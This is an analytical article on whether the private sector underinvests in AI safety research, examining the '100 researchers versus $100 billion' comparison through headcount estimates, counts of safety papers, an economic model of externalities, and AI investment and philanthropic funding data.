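# Does the private sector invest too little in AI safety research? The claim of 100 researchers against $100 billion

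## The claim about 100 researchers and 100 billion dollars

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, from a chatbot helping someone make a weapon to systems more capable than people escaping human control. Companies that build AI do some of this research, and universities, charities and governments do or fund the rest. In early 2020s debates over whether there was enough of it, people often said that about 100 people worked full-time on making advanced AI safe, while investors put roughly $100 billion into AI in 2022. They usually concluded that companies, left to themselves, spend too little on safety.

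The comparison dates from the months around OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Ian Hogarth (2023), an investor in more than 50 AI start-ups, wrote in the *Financial Times* essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* that a "huge wave of capital and talent" followed. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Late that month, more than 1,800 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on anything more powerful. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause*, published on 12 April, recommended more funding for technical safety research.

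The people already doing such research worked in a few company teams, some young non-profits and a handful of university groups. The *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021), an annual review of the field, described the team at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, as the largest and most established. It also mentioned Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had just founded, and two new non-profits, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, which had ten people. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley had operated since 2016.

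The sentence about 100 researchers and $100 billion contains three claims, and each can be true while the others are false. The descriptive claim is that few people worked on AI safety, the comparative claim is that they were few relative to the money going into AI, and the evaluative claim is that they were too few because companies lack the incentive to fund more. A count can settle the descriptive claim once someone has decided whom to count. Testing the comparative claim requires two quantities in the same unit, but the sentence compares people with dollars. The evaluative claim needs an argument about what more research would achieve and who would benefit from it, which a count can't provide.

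### Whom to count

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. AI safety research includes alignment, but also work such as testing models for dangerous abilities and finding ways to get useful work out of a model that nobody trusts. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), these last two branches are so new that a count in 2022 would have found hardly anyone in them. Wider counts also include policy and governance work. Capability research is work on making AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply.

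The line between safety and capability work is sometimes unclear. Hogarth cites the training that led GPT-4 to decline questions about how to self-harm as an example of alignment work. A company would have trouble selling a chatbot without that training, so one person might count the researcher who did it as a safety researcher and another as a product developer. In a field of about 100 people, a few dozen such decisions change the total substantially.

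Part-time work also affects the number of researchers, so careful counts use full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working time. A professor who spends a fifth of her working time on alignment adds 1 to a headcount but 0.2 to an FTE count.

### People beside money

Private investment is money that investors put into privately held companies. It differs from research spending and from capital expenditure, which is what companies spend on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* put global private investment in AI at $91.9 billion in 2022, which is the likely basis of "roughly $100 billion". Quartz's *Annual corporate investment in AI is 13 times greater* reported a broader Stanford total for the same year, $189.6 billion, which also included mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings.

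Money invested in a company pays for whatever the company does, so the $91.9 billion can't all be counted as spending on capability rather than safety. By Hogarth and Benaich's count, 42% of Anthropic's staff worked on alignment in 2021. The figure also leaves out what Google spent on DeepMind from its own revenue, because that isn't private investment.

The claim compares people with dollars, so the researchers first have to be converted into a cost. If each of the 100 researchers costs $1 million a year, including computing, the total is $100 million, or a thousandth of $100 billion. Comparing the number of researchers on each side gives a similar ratio. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that about 100 researchers worked on safety and more than 100,000 on capabilities, according to *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*,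 a forum post that collects such estimates.

Other measures give a larger share. Hogarth wrote that 2% of DeepMind's staff and about 7% of OpenAI's worked on alignment. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported a Georgetown University count of 172,621 AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, of which 5% dealt with safety. The share for China was 1%.

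Safety has a small share in all of these except Anthropic's staff list, so the comparative claim seems roughly right. But the size of that share varies. 5% is fifty times 0.1%, and much of the difference probably comes from what each source counted as safety work. Someone who hears "100 people against $100 billion" can't tell which of these ratios is meant.

### Why a small share need not be too small

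The share of a budget spent on something doesn't show whether the spending is adequate. That depends on what the next dollar would buy. A family that builds a house for $400,000 might spend only $100 on smoke alarms, or one part in 4,000. That is enough if every room has an alarm, because another would add almost nothing. The same family might spend $40,000 on the foundations, a tenth of the budget, and that could be far too little if the ground is soft.

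Economists build that question into the definition. Underinvestment is spending below the level at which one more dollar would bring society one more dollar of benefit. Let *s* be what a company spends on safety research, *p*(*s*) the benefit that the next dollar brings the company, and *e*(*s*) the benefit that the same dollar brings everyone else. Suppose that both shrink as *s* grows, since the most useful work comes first. A company that looks only to its own profit goes on spending until

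*p*(*s*) = 1,

while the best level for society is the one at which

*p*(*s*) + *e*(*s*) = 1.

If *e*(*s*) is above zero when the company stops adding to its safety spending, it has stopped too early. Total investment in AI appears in neither equation, so safety's share of the budget doesn't by itself show whether the company underinvests. Suppose the last dollar spent on safety earned the company a dollar, and the next would still be worth 50 cents to outsiders. The company then underinvests, whether safety takes a thousandth of its budget or 40%. If outsiders would gain nothing from the next dollar, a thousandth can be exactly right.

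The small number of researchers is still some evidence of underinvestment. If the most useful work gets done first, a field of 100 people may well have cheap and valuable work left to do. Todd gave his figure to make this point, in reply to people who thought AI safety already had as many researchers as it could use. But the inference depends on the size of the field and the difficulty of its problems. It would be just as strong if investors had put only $10 billion into AI in 2022, except to the extent that more investment makes the systems more dangerous and the problems more urgent.

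Two things can make *e*(*s*) positive. The first is an externality, a cost or benefit to other people that the decision-maker does not take into account. In the economic model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), for example, private investors take the economy-wide risk as given, so they ignore how much their own investment adds to it.

The other is a spillover, the benefit that others get from a company's research without paying for it. If one laboratory publishes a way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, every rival can use the method the next day. Such research comes close to what economists call a public good, which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) defines as something available to all that one person can use without leaving less for others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives spillovers and upfront costs as reasons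 to "strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory safety research. Without measurements of *p* and *e*, this reasoning supports little more than a suspicion.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is similarly cautious. It notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and concludes that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to invest in research that would reduce them. Incentives may also differ between companies. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In this model, the provider may underinvest in safety because it does not receive the full value of what it spends, while competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The evaluative claim is therefore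 most plausible for companies that build the underlying models.

Much of the evidence offered at the time that the private sector invested too little was testimony. Hogarth wrote that he had found it hard to persuade other investors to fund alignment because venture capital rewarded the race for capabilities. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* argued that market forces leave whole areas of AI modelling under-explored, and that the US government should pay for training runs with no obvious commercial value. Hogarth and Benaich cited a survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. In it, 68% thought the field should give safety a higher priority, up from 49% in a 2016 survey. That is a large majority of people who know the subject, but the question was about priorities in general, so the result doesn't show whether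 companies were the ones falling short.

### Where the two numbers come from

It is unknown who first compared 100 researchers with $100 billion. The two numbers have separate histories, and the number of researchers is easier to trace.

In October 2021 Hogarth and Benaich reported, from their own research, that fewer than 100 people worked on alignment at seven leading companies and academic laboratories. A note said that this figure covered only long-term alignment research, not safety work on nearer-term problems. The report's summary gave a different figure of fewer than 50 researchers working full-time on AI safety at the major laboratories. The larger figure was for a narrower kind of work, though at a wider set of institutions.

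Todd reached his 2022 figure of 100 by multiplying about ten groups by about ten researchers each, up from some 30 people in 2017. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites other, similar estimates: about 150 in one 2022 post and 100 to 200 in another. Its own total for 2022 was higher, at 400 full-time equivalents including non-technical work, according to the follow-up *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025).

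The State of AI Report (2022), published that October, estimated that large AI laboratories had 300 safety researchers, up from fewer than 100 in its 2021 edition. Some of the rise may come from a change of label, since the earlier figure covered only alignment. Yet in April 2023 Hogarth went back to the 2021 figure, giving its date, in his *Financial Times* essay. A reader who compared that figure with the investment total for 2022 was using a headcount from a year earlier, although the report's own count had since tripled.

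The $91.9 billion that Stanford HAI reported for 2022 was down from 2021, the first annual fall in a decade. ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of 2022, so most of that money was invested before the rush that made the comparison famous.

Other writers of the period made the same complaint with different numbers, or with none. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), a report for the Tony Blair Institute, proposed a British national laboratory for safe AI. Its section on safety describes a shortage of talent in safety as opposed to capability, but gives no figure for either. Hogarth's essay used $20 billion rather than $100 billion. This was the amount raised by at least eight organisations trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems able to do any task that a human can. The smaller figure is a better match for a count of alignment researchers because it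 leaves out the many companies that only apply AI to fields such as finance, health or transport, whose products worried few alignment researchers.

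## How many people work on AI safety

Estimates for 2022 range from about 100 people to about 400, and the most detailed count for 2025 is about 1,100. Counting everyone who has written a paper on AI safety or AI ethics brings the number above 20,000. The people behind these estimates disagree about some facts, such as the size of companies' safety teams, but most of the spread comes from what they chose to count.

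### Estimates for 2020 to 2023

Many of the early estimates came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Its members wanted the number to judge how much a newcomer could add. A Vox article put the number of people working full-time on technical safety at about 50 in 2020. A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, put the number of technical researchers at about 150, up from about five a decade earlier. Benjamin Todd's figure of 100 is from the same year.

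Todd's charity, 80,000 Hours, put the number at 300 for 2022, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,500. It drew on AI Watch, a website that lists people and organisations in the field. The site's developer, Issa Rice, warns that a listing mostly shows a social connection with the AI safety community, and critics noticed that several well-known researchers were missing. In January 2023, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised the charity's estimate to 400 full-time equivalents. According to *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, the new interval was 200 to 1,000, and about three quarters of the 400 did technical research. The charity thought that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, but it was highly uncertain about that number.

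Stephen McAleese had reached the same total of 400, made up of 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff, in his 2022 forum post collecting the earlier estimates. He listed organisations and estimated how many people worked on safety at each. He counted only work to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity or its long-term prospects, so he left out research on self-driving cars and biased algorithms. About 80 of the people he counted were outside the organisations on his list. He found them by looking up each person who had posted in the previous six months on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research.

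McAleese's estimate of 100 non-technical staff counts people working on policy, governance and strategy, while Todd's 100 referred to researchers in safety groups. Readers disputed McAleese's number too. One argued that his earlier estimate of 93 should have been about 55, because many staff at the listed institutes worked on other subjects. McAleese then dropped two organisations that had no full-time researchers and cut his figure for a third from 10 to 4, but he also added people whom readers said he had missed.

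### McAleese's count for 2025

In 2025 McAleese repeated the exercise on a larger scale. He searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that compiles reports from the web, and then visited their websites. For each organisation he looked at the team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of FTEs. His guesses added up to 620 FTEs in 68 active technical organisations and 489 FTEs in 45 non-technical ones, though some organisations are on both lists. The largest technical organisation is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the largest non-technical one is the European AI Office. He put each at 50 FTEs.

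This is a count of people at organisations known for AI safety. An academic who works on technical safety objected that it missed several Chinese groups, as well as many people who do safety work, some of them full-time, at places that don't describe themselves as safety organisations. McAleese agreed. He gave the example of a researcher who divides her time between testing models on benchmarks and developing new alignment methods. His total would not include her, even as half an FTE.

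Other errors make the count too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese had entered at 25 FTEs, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was about the governance of very advanced AI. McAleese replied that he had tried to guess what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on safety and may have guessed too high. The non-technical list also includes campaigners, such as the 20 FTEs at Pause AI, who would not call themselves researchers. The academic critic expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, which seems right for technical work but is less clear for non-technical work.

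The estimates for AI companies are the least reliable. McAleese put Anthropic at 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15, a combined 85, or 14% of the technical total. One reader was surprised by the low figures for Anthropic and DeepMind, and another thought DeepMind's team exceeded 40. McAleese said he had read the companies' research agendas and papers and counted teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He accepted that his estimates could be too low, since these companies had grown fast and some staff worked on safety only part of the time.

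The State of AI Report counted 300 safety researchers at large AI laboratories in 2022, three years before McAleese found 85 at three of the largest. These companies are unlikely to have lost most of their safety researchers in between, so the two counts must differ in which staff they include. If McAleese's count for the three companies were three times as large, his total for technical researchers would rise from 620 to 790.

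His table also mistakenly lists Apart Research, a non-profit, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. When a reader pointed this out, McAleese said he would remove the duplicate. The copy of the post on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers in AI safety, has 604 technical FTEs at 67 organisations and 500 non-technical FTEs at 49. The changes are very small compared with the uncertainty about companies and universities.

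### How fast the field has grown

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his technical figures for 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year. That is probably too low, because he used each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since it began, as he confirmed in the comments on LessWrong. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started, and Anthropic as having 40 in 2021. This method leaves out growth within organisations, so all of the measured growth comes from new ones opening.

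The effect is large in 2015. The technical organisations in the table that existed then add up to 56 FTEs, including 30 at DeepMind. A reader who had been in the field at the time remembered at most 30 people in total, and McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high. Growing from 56 to 620 in ten years requires 27% a year, and starting from 30 requires 35%. In his 2022 post, McAleese found growth of 28% a year using the more realistic assumption that each organisation grew steadily from its start to its present size.

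Another reader noticed that the new series had more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the old one had fewer than 50. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had already worked in the field for years, he is probably missing many now, and the true number could be 50% to 100% higher than his. Part of the revision came from the change of method, which weakens the argument. But McAleese also attributed the higher figures to adding more organisations, so the argument still holds in part.

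One reader estimated that capability research was growing by 30% to 40% a year, noting that OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 and that the yearly number of machine-learning papers roughly doubles every two years. Safety research was falling behind if it grew by 21% a year and about keeping pace if it grew by 35%, but we can't tell from McAleese's data which rate is right.

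### Research by people outside the field

University researchers do a lot of work that might make advanced AI safer, though they may not think of it as safety research. An essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum around 2020 argued that their contribution to safety is of at least the same order of magnitude as the dedicated safety community's.

The argument depends on two overlaps. Some work on capabilities also makes present systems safer: a system that stops working when its input is slightly noisy is both less useful and less safe. And some work on the safety of present systems will help with much more advanced ones. Let *C* be the share of AI research that aims at capabilities and *S* the share that aims at the safety of present systems. Let *o* be the fraction of capability work that also makes present systems safer, and *t* the fraction of work on the safety of present systems that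 carries over to advanced AI. The relevant share of all AI research is then

*R* = *C* × *o* × *t* + *S* × *t* = *t* × (*C* × *o* + *S*).

The essay multiplied this share by its estimate of the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, 84,000 to 103,000. It then reduced the result by 80%, assuming that an hour of adjacent work is worth a fifth as much as an hour aimed directly at the problem.

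As an illustration, suppose there are 90,000 academics, *C* is 90%, *S* is 2%, *o* is 5% and *t* is 10%. Then *R* is 0.65%, or 585 people, who count as 117 after the discount. That is about the same as Todd's estimate for the whole dedicated field. But *R* is proportional to *t*, so if only 1% of the work carries over instead of 10%, the 117 falls to 12.

Critics of the essay mostly disagreed about *t* and the discount. One thought that the central problems of alignment need people who are trying to solve them, and guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work by value. The critic noted that the essay listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, then two from the dedicated community in a single year that the essay's author thought more significant. The author replied that the nine were just examples, and that headcount was easier to measure than value. Another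 reader, who deployed AI in hospital radiology, agreed that universities and companies did a lot of work on robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs), but believed that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did little to reveal how models really work. The right value of *t* may therefore vary a lot by subject.

Todd argued that every cause gets some help from people working on something else, so the academic contribution makes AI safety look less neglected relative to other problems only if it gets more of this help than they do. The essay still describes the field as extremely small compared with investment in capabilities, and does not claim that the problem is under control. It makes a good case against counting the universities' contribution as zero. But nobody in the exchange had a measurement of *t*, so that contribution could be anywhere from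 negligible to most of the field.

### Safety's share of AI papers

People have counted AI safety papers more thoroughly than AI safety researchers because papers leave a public record. The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which also produced the 5% figure for American papers. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO's update, reported about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. The annual number quadrupled over those years, but the share was still about 2% because AI research overall also grew.

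To find the articles, ETO had analysts label a sample by hand and wrote rules, based on keywords and other clues, to pick out similar ones. It kept a rule if at least 74% of the articles it selected from a test sample were about safety. A classifier trained on the results then sorted all the English-language AI articles in ETO's database. ETO defines safety research broadly, as research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". This includes robustness, explainability, bias, testing, and the monitoring and control of AI systems, but mostly excludes public policy. The count also misses research that companies don't publish and articles published only in Chinese.

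Other estimates from those years are close to ETO's. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) estimated that about 2% of papers at leading machine-learning conferences were safety-relevant, and *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) put the share at 1% to 3% for AI publications generally.

Those shares are now out of date for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three best-known machine-learning conferences. In 2026 a small team had a language model classify all 55,794 papers accepted there since 2019, using their titles and abstracts. The model counted a paper as AI safety only if it dealt with frontier systems or misalignment, and put work on fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in other classes. By this narrower definition, safety's share of papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. It was 8.3% in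 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS.

The three conferences also grew quickly over the same period, from 3,669 accepted papers in 2020 to about 12,300 in 2025, according to the totals in *Whose Safety?* (2026). Safety papers rose from 26 to 744, so their number grew much faster than their share of all accepted papers. A model that classifies papers from titles and abstracts alone will get some wrong, but such errors are unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

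The team also looked for ties between the safety papers and known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019 five of the nine papers had such a tie. In 2026 only 150 of the 954 papers it could check had one. The team estimates that it missed about a tenth of the organisations' affiliations, which would change these counts only slightly. About five in six recent safety papers at these conferences therefore come from people whom a list of safety organisations would probably overlook. This is much better evidence than the essay gave that such lists leave out a lot of research. The team did not rate the papers for relevance to extreme risks, so the counts do not show how useful the research is.

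The share of safety papers also depends on which papers are counted. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI from leading companies and universities. That is 12%, six times ETO's share, in a sample without the vast applied literature that ETO includes. The paper also describes companies keeping more of their findings internal. If a company publishes less capabilities research to protect its products but keeps publishing on safety, the share of safety papers rises even if no one does more safety research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which counted the publications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warned that such figures have a dubious connection to what one really wants to know.

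*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) searched a body of papers for 114 keywords from safety research and 102 from ethics, and used a language model to check the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Based on their keywords, 45% of the papers were purely about safety, 46% were purely about ethics, and the rest were mixed. An author with a single paper counts the same as someone who works on the subject full time. If the average author spent a tenth of their working time on the subject, 20,690 authors would equal about 2,000 full-time equivalents across safety and ethics.

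### Four people and three ways of counting

Whether someone counts as working on AI safety depends on the counting method. The table gives the likely result under three methods for four hypothetical people: a researcher who studies the inside of language models at an AI company, a researcher who works on robustness at a university, an engineer who builds tests for dangerous abilities, and an analyst who studies AI policy at a think tank. The first method counts only people working on the alignment of advanced AI, the second counts staff of safety organisations, as McAleese does, and the third counts people who wrote articles that meet ETO's definition.

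| | Alignment researchers only | Staff of safety organisations | Authors of safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researcher at a company | Yes | Yes, if her team works full-time on it | Only if the company publishes her work |
| Robustness researcher at a university | Usually not | Only if her group is on the list | Yes |
| Evaluation engineer | Usually not | Yes at a body such as the AI Security Institute | Only if she is an author of the papers |
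| Policy analyst | No | Yes, but in the non-technical total | Usually not |

The narrowest method counts one of the four. The organisation list probably includes three and omits the robustness researcher, while the article count includes her and omits the policy analyst. The methods therefore differ in which people they count as well as how many, and none reliably includes all four.

Robustness is the most contested of these cases. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) includes it as one of the three, with interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what people want from their behaviour or feedback. Someone worried mainly about AI escaping human control might answer that a paper on how a car's camera misreads a dirty road sign has little to do with that. Whether to count robustness is the same question as what value to give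 *t*, and Tsinghua University's place in the field depends on the answer. ETO ranks Tsinghua fifth in the world for safety articles, but McAleese's technical list has no entry for it.

80,000 Hours seems to have widened its definition since 2023. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online summary, attributes to the charity an estimate that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including staff at large AI companies and universities. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* adds that not all of them work on the danger of AI systems seeking power for themselves. The increase from 400 to several thousand doesn't show that the field grew, because the later figure covers more kinds of risk.

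### The number of capability researchers

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who later joined OpenAI, compared about 300 alignment researchers with 100,000 people working on capabilities, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300. He took the 300 from McAleese's post. He had much weaker evidence for the 100,000. He noted that 30,000 people had attended ICML in 2021 and thought it plausible that the world had at least 100,000 machine-learning researchers. But conference attendees include students, people who only apply AI, and safety researchers. McAleese had thought Todd's similar figure far too high, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art as capability researchers.

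The ratio also uses a narrow definition of safety and a broad definition of capabilities. The university robustness researcher is not one of the 300, so she is counted among the 100,000, although much of her work may make AI safer.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives a narrower figure for people developing AI, on the order of 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies. The estimate draws partly on Meta's Llama 3 paper, which lists 559 authors. It is rough because companies such as Anthropic and xAI reveal too little to count their technical staff. The same document cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Luan's figure covers only exceptional talent, so it should be compared with the number of top safety researchers,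 which nobody has counted.

The 5,000 should be compared with the number of safety staff at the same companies. McAleese's figure of 85 would make safety staff about 1 in 60 of those companies' researchers, or 1 in 20 if he missed two thirds of the company teams. Aschenbrenner's example from inside a company was in this range. He wrote that about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff, just under 2%, were on its scalable alignment team, which worked on supervising systems more capable than people. Hogarth put the share of OpenAI's staff working on alignment higher, at about 7% in the same year. On either figure, the imbalance inside companies looks much smaller than 1 to 300, though still large.

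### Counts for 2026

Nobody seems to have published a headcount of the whole field for 2026. A review of hiring in AI safety, written that spring, lists a reliable estimate among the information that should exist but doesn't, and uses the 80,000 Hours figure from 2023 instead. If the 21% annual growth that McAleese fitted continued for another year, there would be about 750 technical FTEs in 2026, but that figure would have all the same omissions as his estimate of 620.

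The number of newcomers suggests that the field may have grown faster. The same review forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, several times the number of technical staff McAleese counted. Many will not stay in the field, and some will attend more than one programme. MATS, a selective programme for new safety researchers, reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. According to the review, the rate across all the fellowships is probably no higher and might be lower. If a fifth of the 2026 fellows found full-time technical jobs, that alone would add 400 to 500 people. There may not be that many jobs, because organisations report a shortage of senior researchers to supervise beginners.

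Better figures for companies would have to come from the companies themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that frontier developers track the number and seniority of AI researchers on each team, excluding staff who only build products on existing models. These records are meant to show when AI systems begin to replace researchers, but they would also show how many people work on safety. Any such headcount can mislead, however, because a team that hands part of its research to AI systems can do more work with fewer people.

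## What the investment and safety funding figures measure

The $100 billion in the claim is a fair rounding of what investors put into private AI companies in 2022, but little of it paid for research on making AI more capable. Much of it went to companies that use AI in other businesses, such as cars, medical services or financial software. Companies working on generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, received only about $3 billion. The main charitable funders gave roughly $115 million to AI safety that year, and what AI companies spent on safety is very uncertain. The ratio of AI investment to safety funding ranges from 25 to 1 to 8,400 to 1, depending on which figures one compares.

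### The investment total for 2022

The AI Index, Stanford HAI's annual collection of statistics, takes its investment data from the company Quid. Quid's software searches news, company records and patents to track the investments of more than 8 million firms. The Index's private investment total covers only AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

Stanford HAI first reported $91.9 billion of AI investment for 2022. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) raised the figure to $103.4 billion, and its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) raised it to $113.0 billion, 23% above the original. The figure can rise years later because Quid keeps adding companies to its database, along with their past deals. The claim's $100 billion falls between the first estimate and the latest.

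These totals are less exact than their decimals suggest. Our World in Data (2025), which republishes some of the Index's data in inflation-adjusted dollars, warns that the source does not fully disclose its method or what it includes. The 2023 edition is also inconsistent about the largest private investments of 2022. Its table lists $2.15 billion for Idience, a South Korean drug company, and $1.5 billion for Uali, an Argentine drone company. These amounts would put both near the top, but the edition's summary mentions neither when it names the three largest deals. If both entries are mistakes, they inflated the total by up to 4%.

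The AI Index's figure for corporate investment, a broader total that includes acquisitions, has also grown, from $189.6 billion for 2022 in the 2023 edition to $253.3 billion in the latest edition. It is an even worse measure of research spending, because the buyer in an acquisition pays the company's previous owners, and the money funds new work only if those owners reinvest it. The two largest acquisitions of 2022 were of Nuance, which makes speech-recognition software, for $19.8 billion, and Citrix, which makes remote-work software, for $17.2 billion.

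### Who received the money

In the 2023 edition, medicine and healthcare received the most private investment, at $6.1 billion. Data management and cloud computing received $5.9 billion, financial technology $5.5 billion, cybersecurity $5.4 billion and retail $4.2 billion. The largest single investment, $2.5 billion, went to GAC Aion, a Chinese maker of electric cars. The largest in the United States was $1.5 billion for Anduril, which builds technology for armed forces and border surveillance. Only one of the five largest American deals went to a frontier developer, Anthropic, which raised $580 million, less than Faire, an online wholesale marketplace.

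Some of these companies do train AI models. A firm that sells software for reading X-rays may employ a dozen machine-learning engineers, but they mostly adapt known methods, and most of the firm's money probably goes on sales staff, hospital trials and regulatory approval. Counting its whole funding round as spending on AI capabilities would be a large overestimate.

The 2023 edition divides private investment into 25 fields, none of which covers companies that build general-purpose models. The 25 fields add up to about $56 billion, so investment in companies such as Anthropic is presumably part of the remaining $35 billion.

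The 2024 edition gives a better idea of their share because it was the first to report generative AI separately. Stanford HAI found that investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023, nearly nine times as much as in 2022. That makes the 2022 amount about $3 billion, or 3% of all private investment in AI that year.

The $3 billion is only a rough guide to spending on advanced models. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2025) notes that the source identifies generative AI firms by keywords and industry tags, so it will have misclassified some firms. The figure also leaves out DeepMind, which had expenses of about $1 billion a year. Adding DeepMind and similar groups at other large companies might double or triple the $3 billion, but it would still be far below $100 billion.

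### Research spending and capital expenditure

Research totals count what organisations spend on research in a given year, wherever the money comes from. Investment totals count money when a company raises it. Suppose a start-up raises $50 million, spends $10 million on research and $20 million on sales, and keeps the rest for later years. The AI Index counts all $50 million in the year of the deal, while a research total would include only the $10 million.

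For large companies, however, the AI Index series understates investment. It excludes publicly traded companies and companies' internal spending on research or infrastructure, according to Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026).

Direct figures for AI research spending are easier to find for governments than for companies. According to IEEE Spectrum, US agencies outside defence allocated $1.7 billion to AI research and development in 2022, and the Department of Defense requested $1.1 billion for unclassified AI research in the 2023 fiscal year. For frontier developers, spending on compute may be the best substitute. Stanford HAI reproduces estimates of this spending for OpenAI and Anthropic from Epoch AI, a research institute. Where possible, the estimates separate compute for research and development from compute for inference, which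 means running finished models for customers. Safety researchers also use compute, so the research and development portion is not all capability spending.

Capital expenditure is much larger than any of these. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) together spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Most of this growth comes from data centres and chips for AI, but the totals also include assets such as Amazon's warehouses.

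Adding capital expenditure to private investment would count some money twice. OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors and use part of it to rent computers from cloud companies, which spend it on data centres. A dollar can therefore appear first as private investment in OpenAI and later as capital expenditure by Microsoft.

Private investment in AI reached $344.7 billion in 2025, about three times the latest figure for 2022, and total corporate investment in AI reached $581.7 billion. Generative AI received $170.9 billion, nearly half of private investment, compared with about 3% in 2022. The objection that most of the money had little to do with advanced AI was strong for 2022 but is therefore much weaker now.

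These totals still can't be divided into capability and safety investment. The largest category in the 2026 edition, at $143.2 billion, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. A company that sells tools for auditing AI systems could be in the same category as one that trains them. Stanford HAI warns against treating the category as a precise measure of any of its parts. The totals also leave out state funding, which matters most for China. Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money for both profit and policy goals, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

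### Philanthropic money for safety

Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in 2022, when it gave the field about $73 million. By 2023, AI safety had received about 12% of its grants. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

Open Philanthropy's total for any one year can differ from what its recipients spend that year, because it often makes grants that last several years and are counted in full at the start. In 2021 it gave the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley $11 million for five years of work. If the centre spent the money evenly, it spent $2.2 million a year.

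Other funders were smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $7 million to AI safety in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, awarded about $32 million between February and August. FTX went bankrupt that November, so some recipients may never have received their money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $5 million, but about 40% of its income came from Open Philanthropy. The four funders together gave about $115 million, counting Open Philanthropy's contribution to the Long-Term Future Fund only once.

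This total is for work on risks from advanced AI, so it excludes most research on subjects such as fairness and privacy. Some of the money went to things other than research, including $457,000 that Open Philanthropy gave in October 2022 for a London training programme for new safety researchers.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that Western donors now give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, two to five times the 2022 total.

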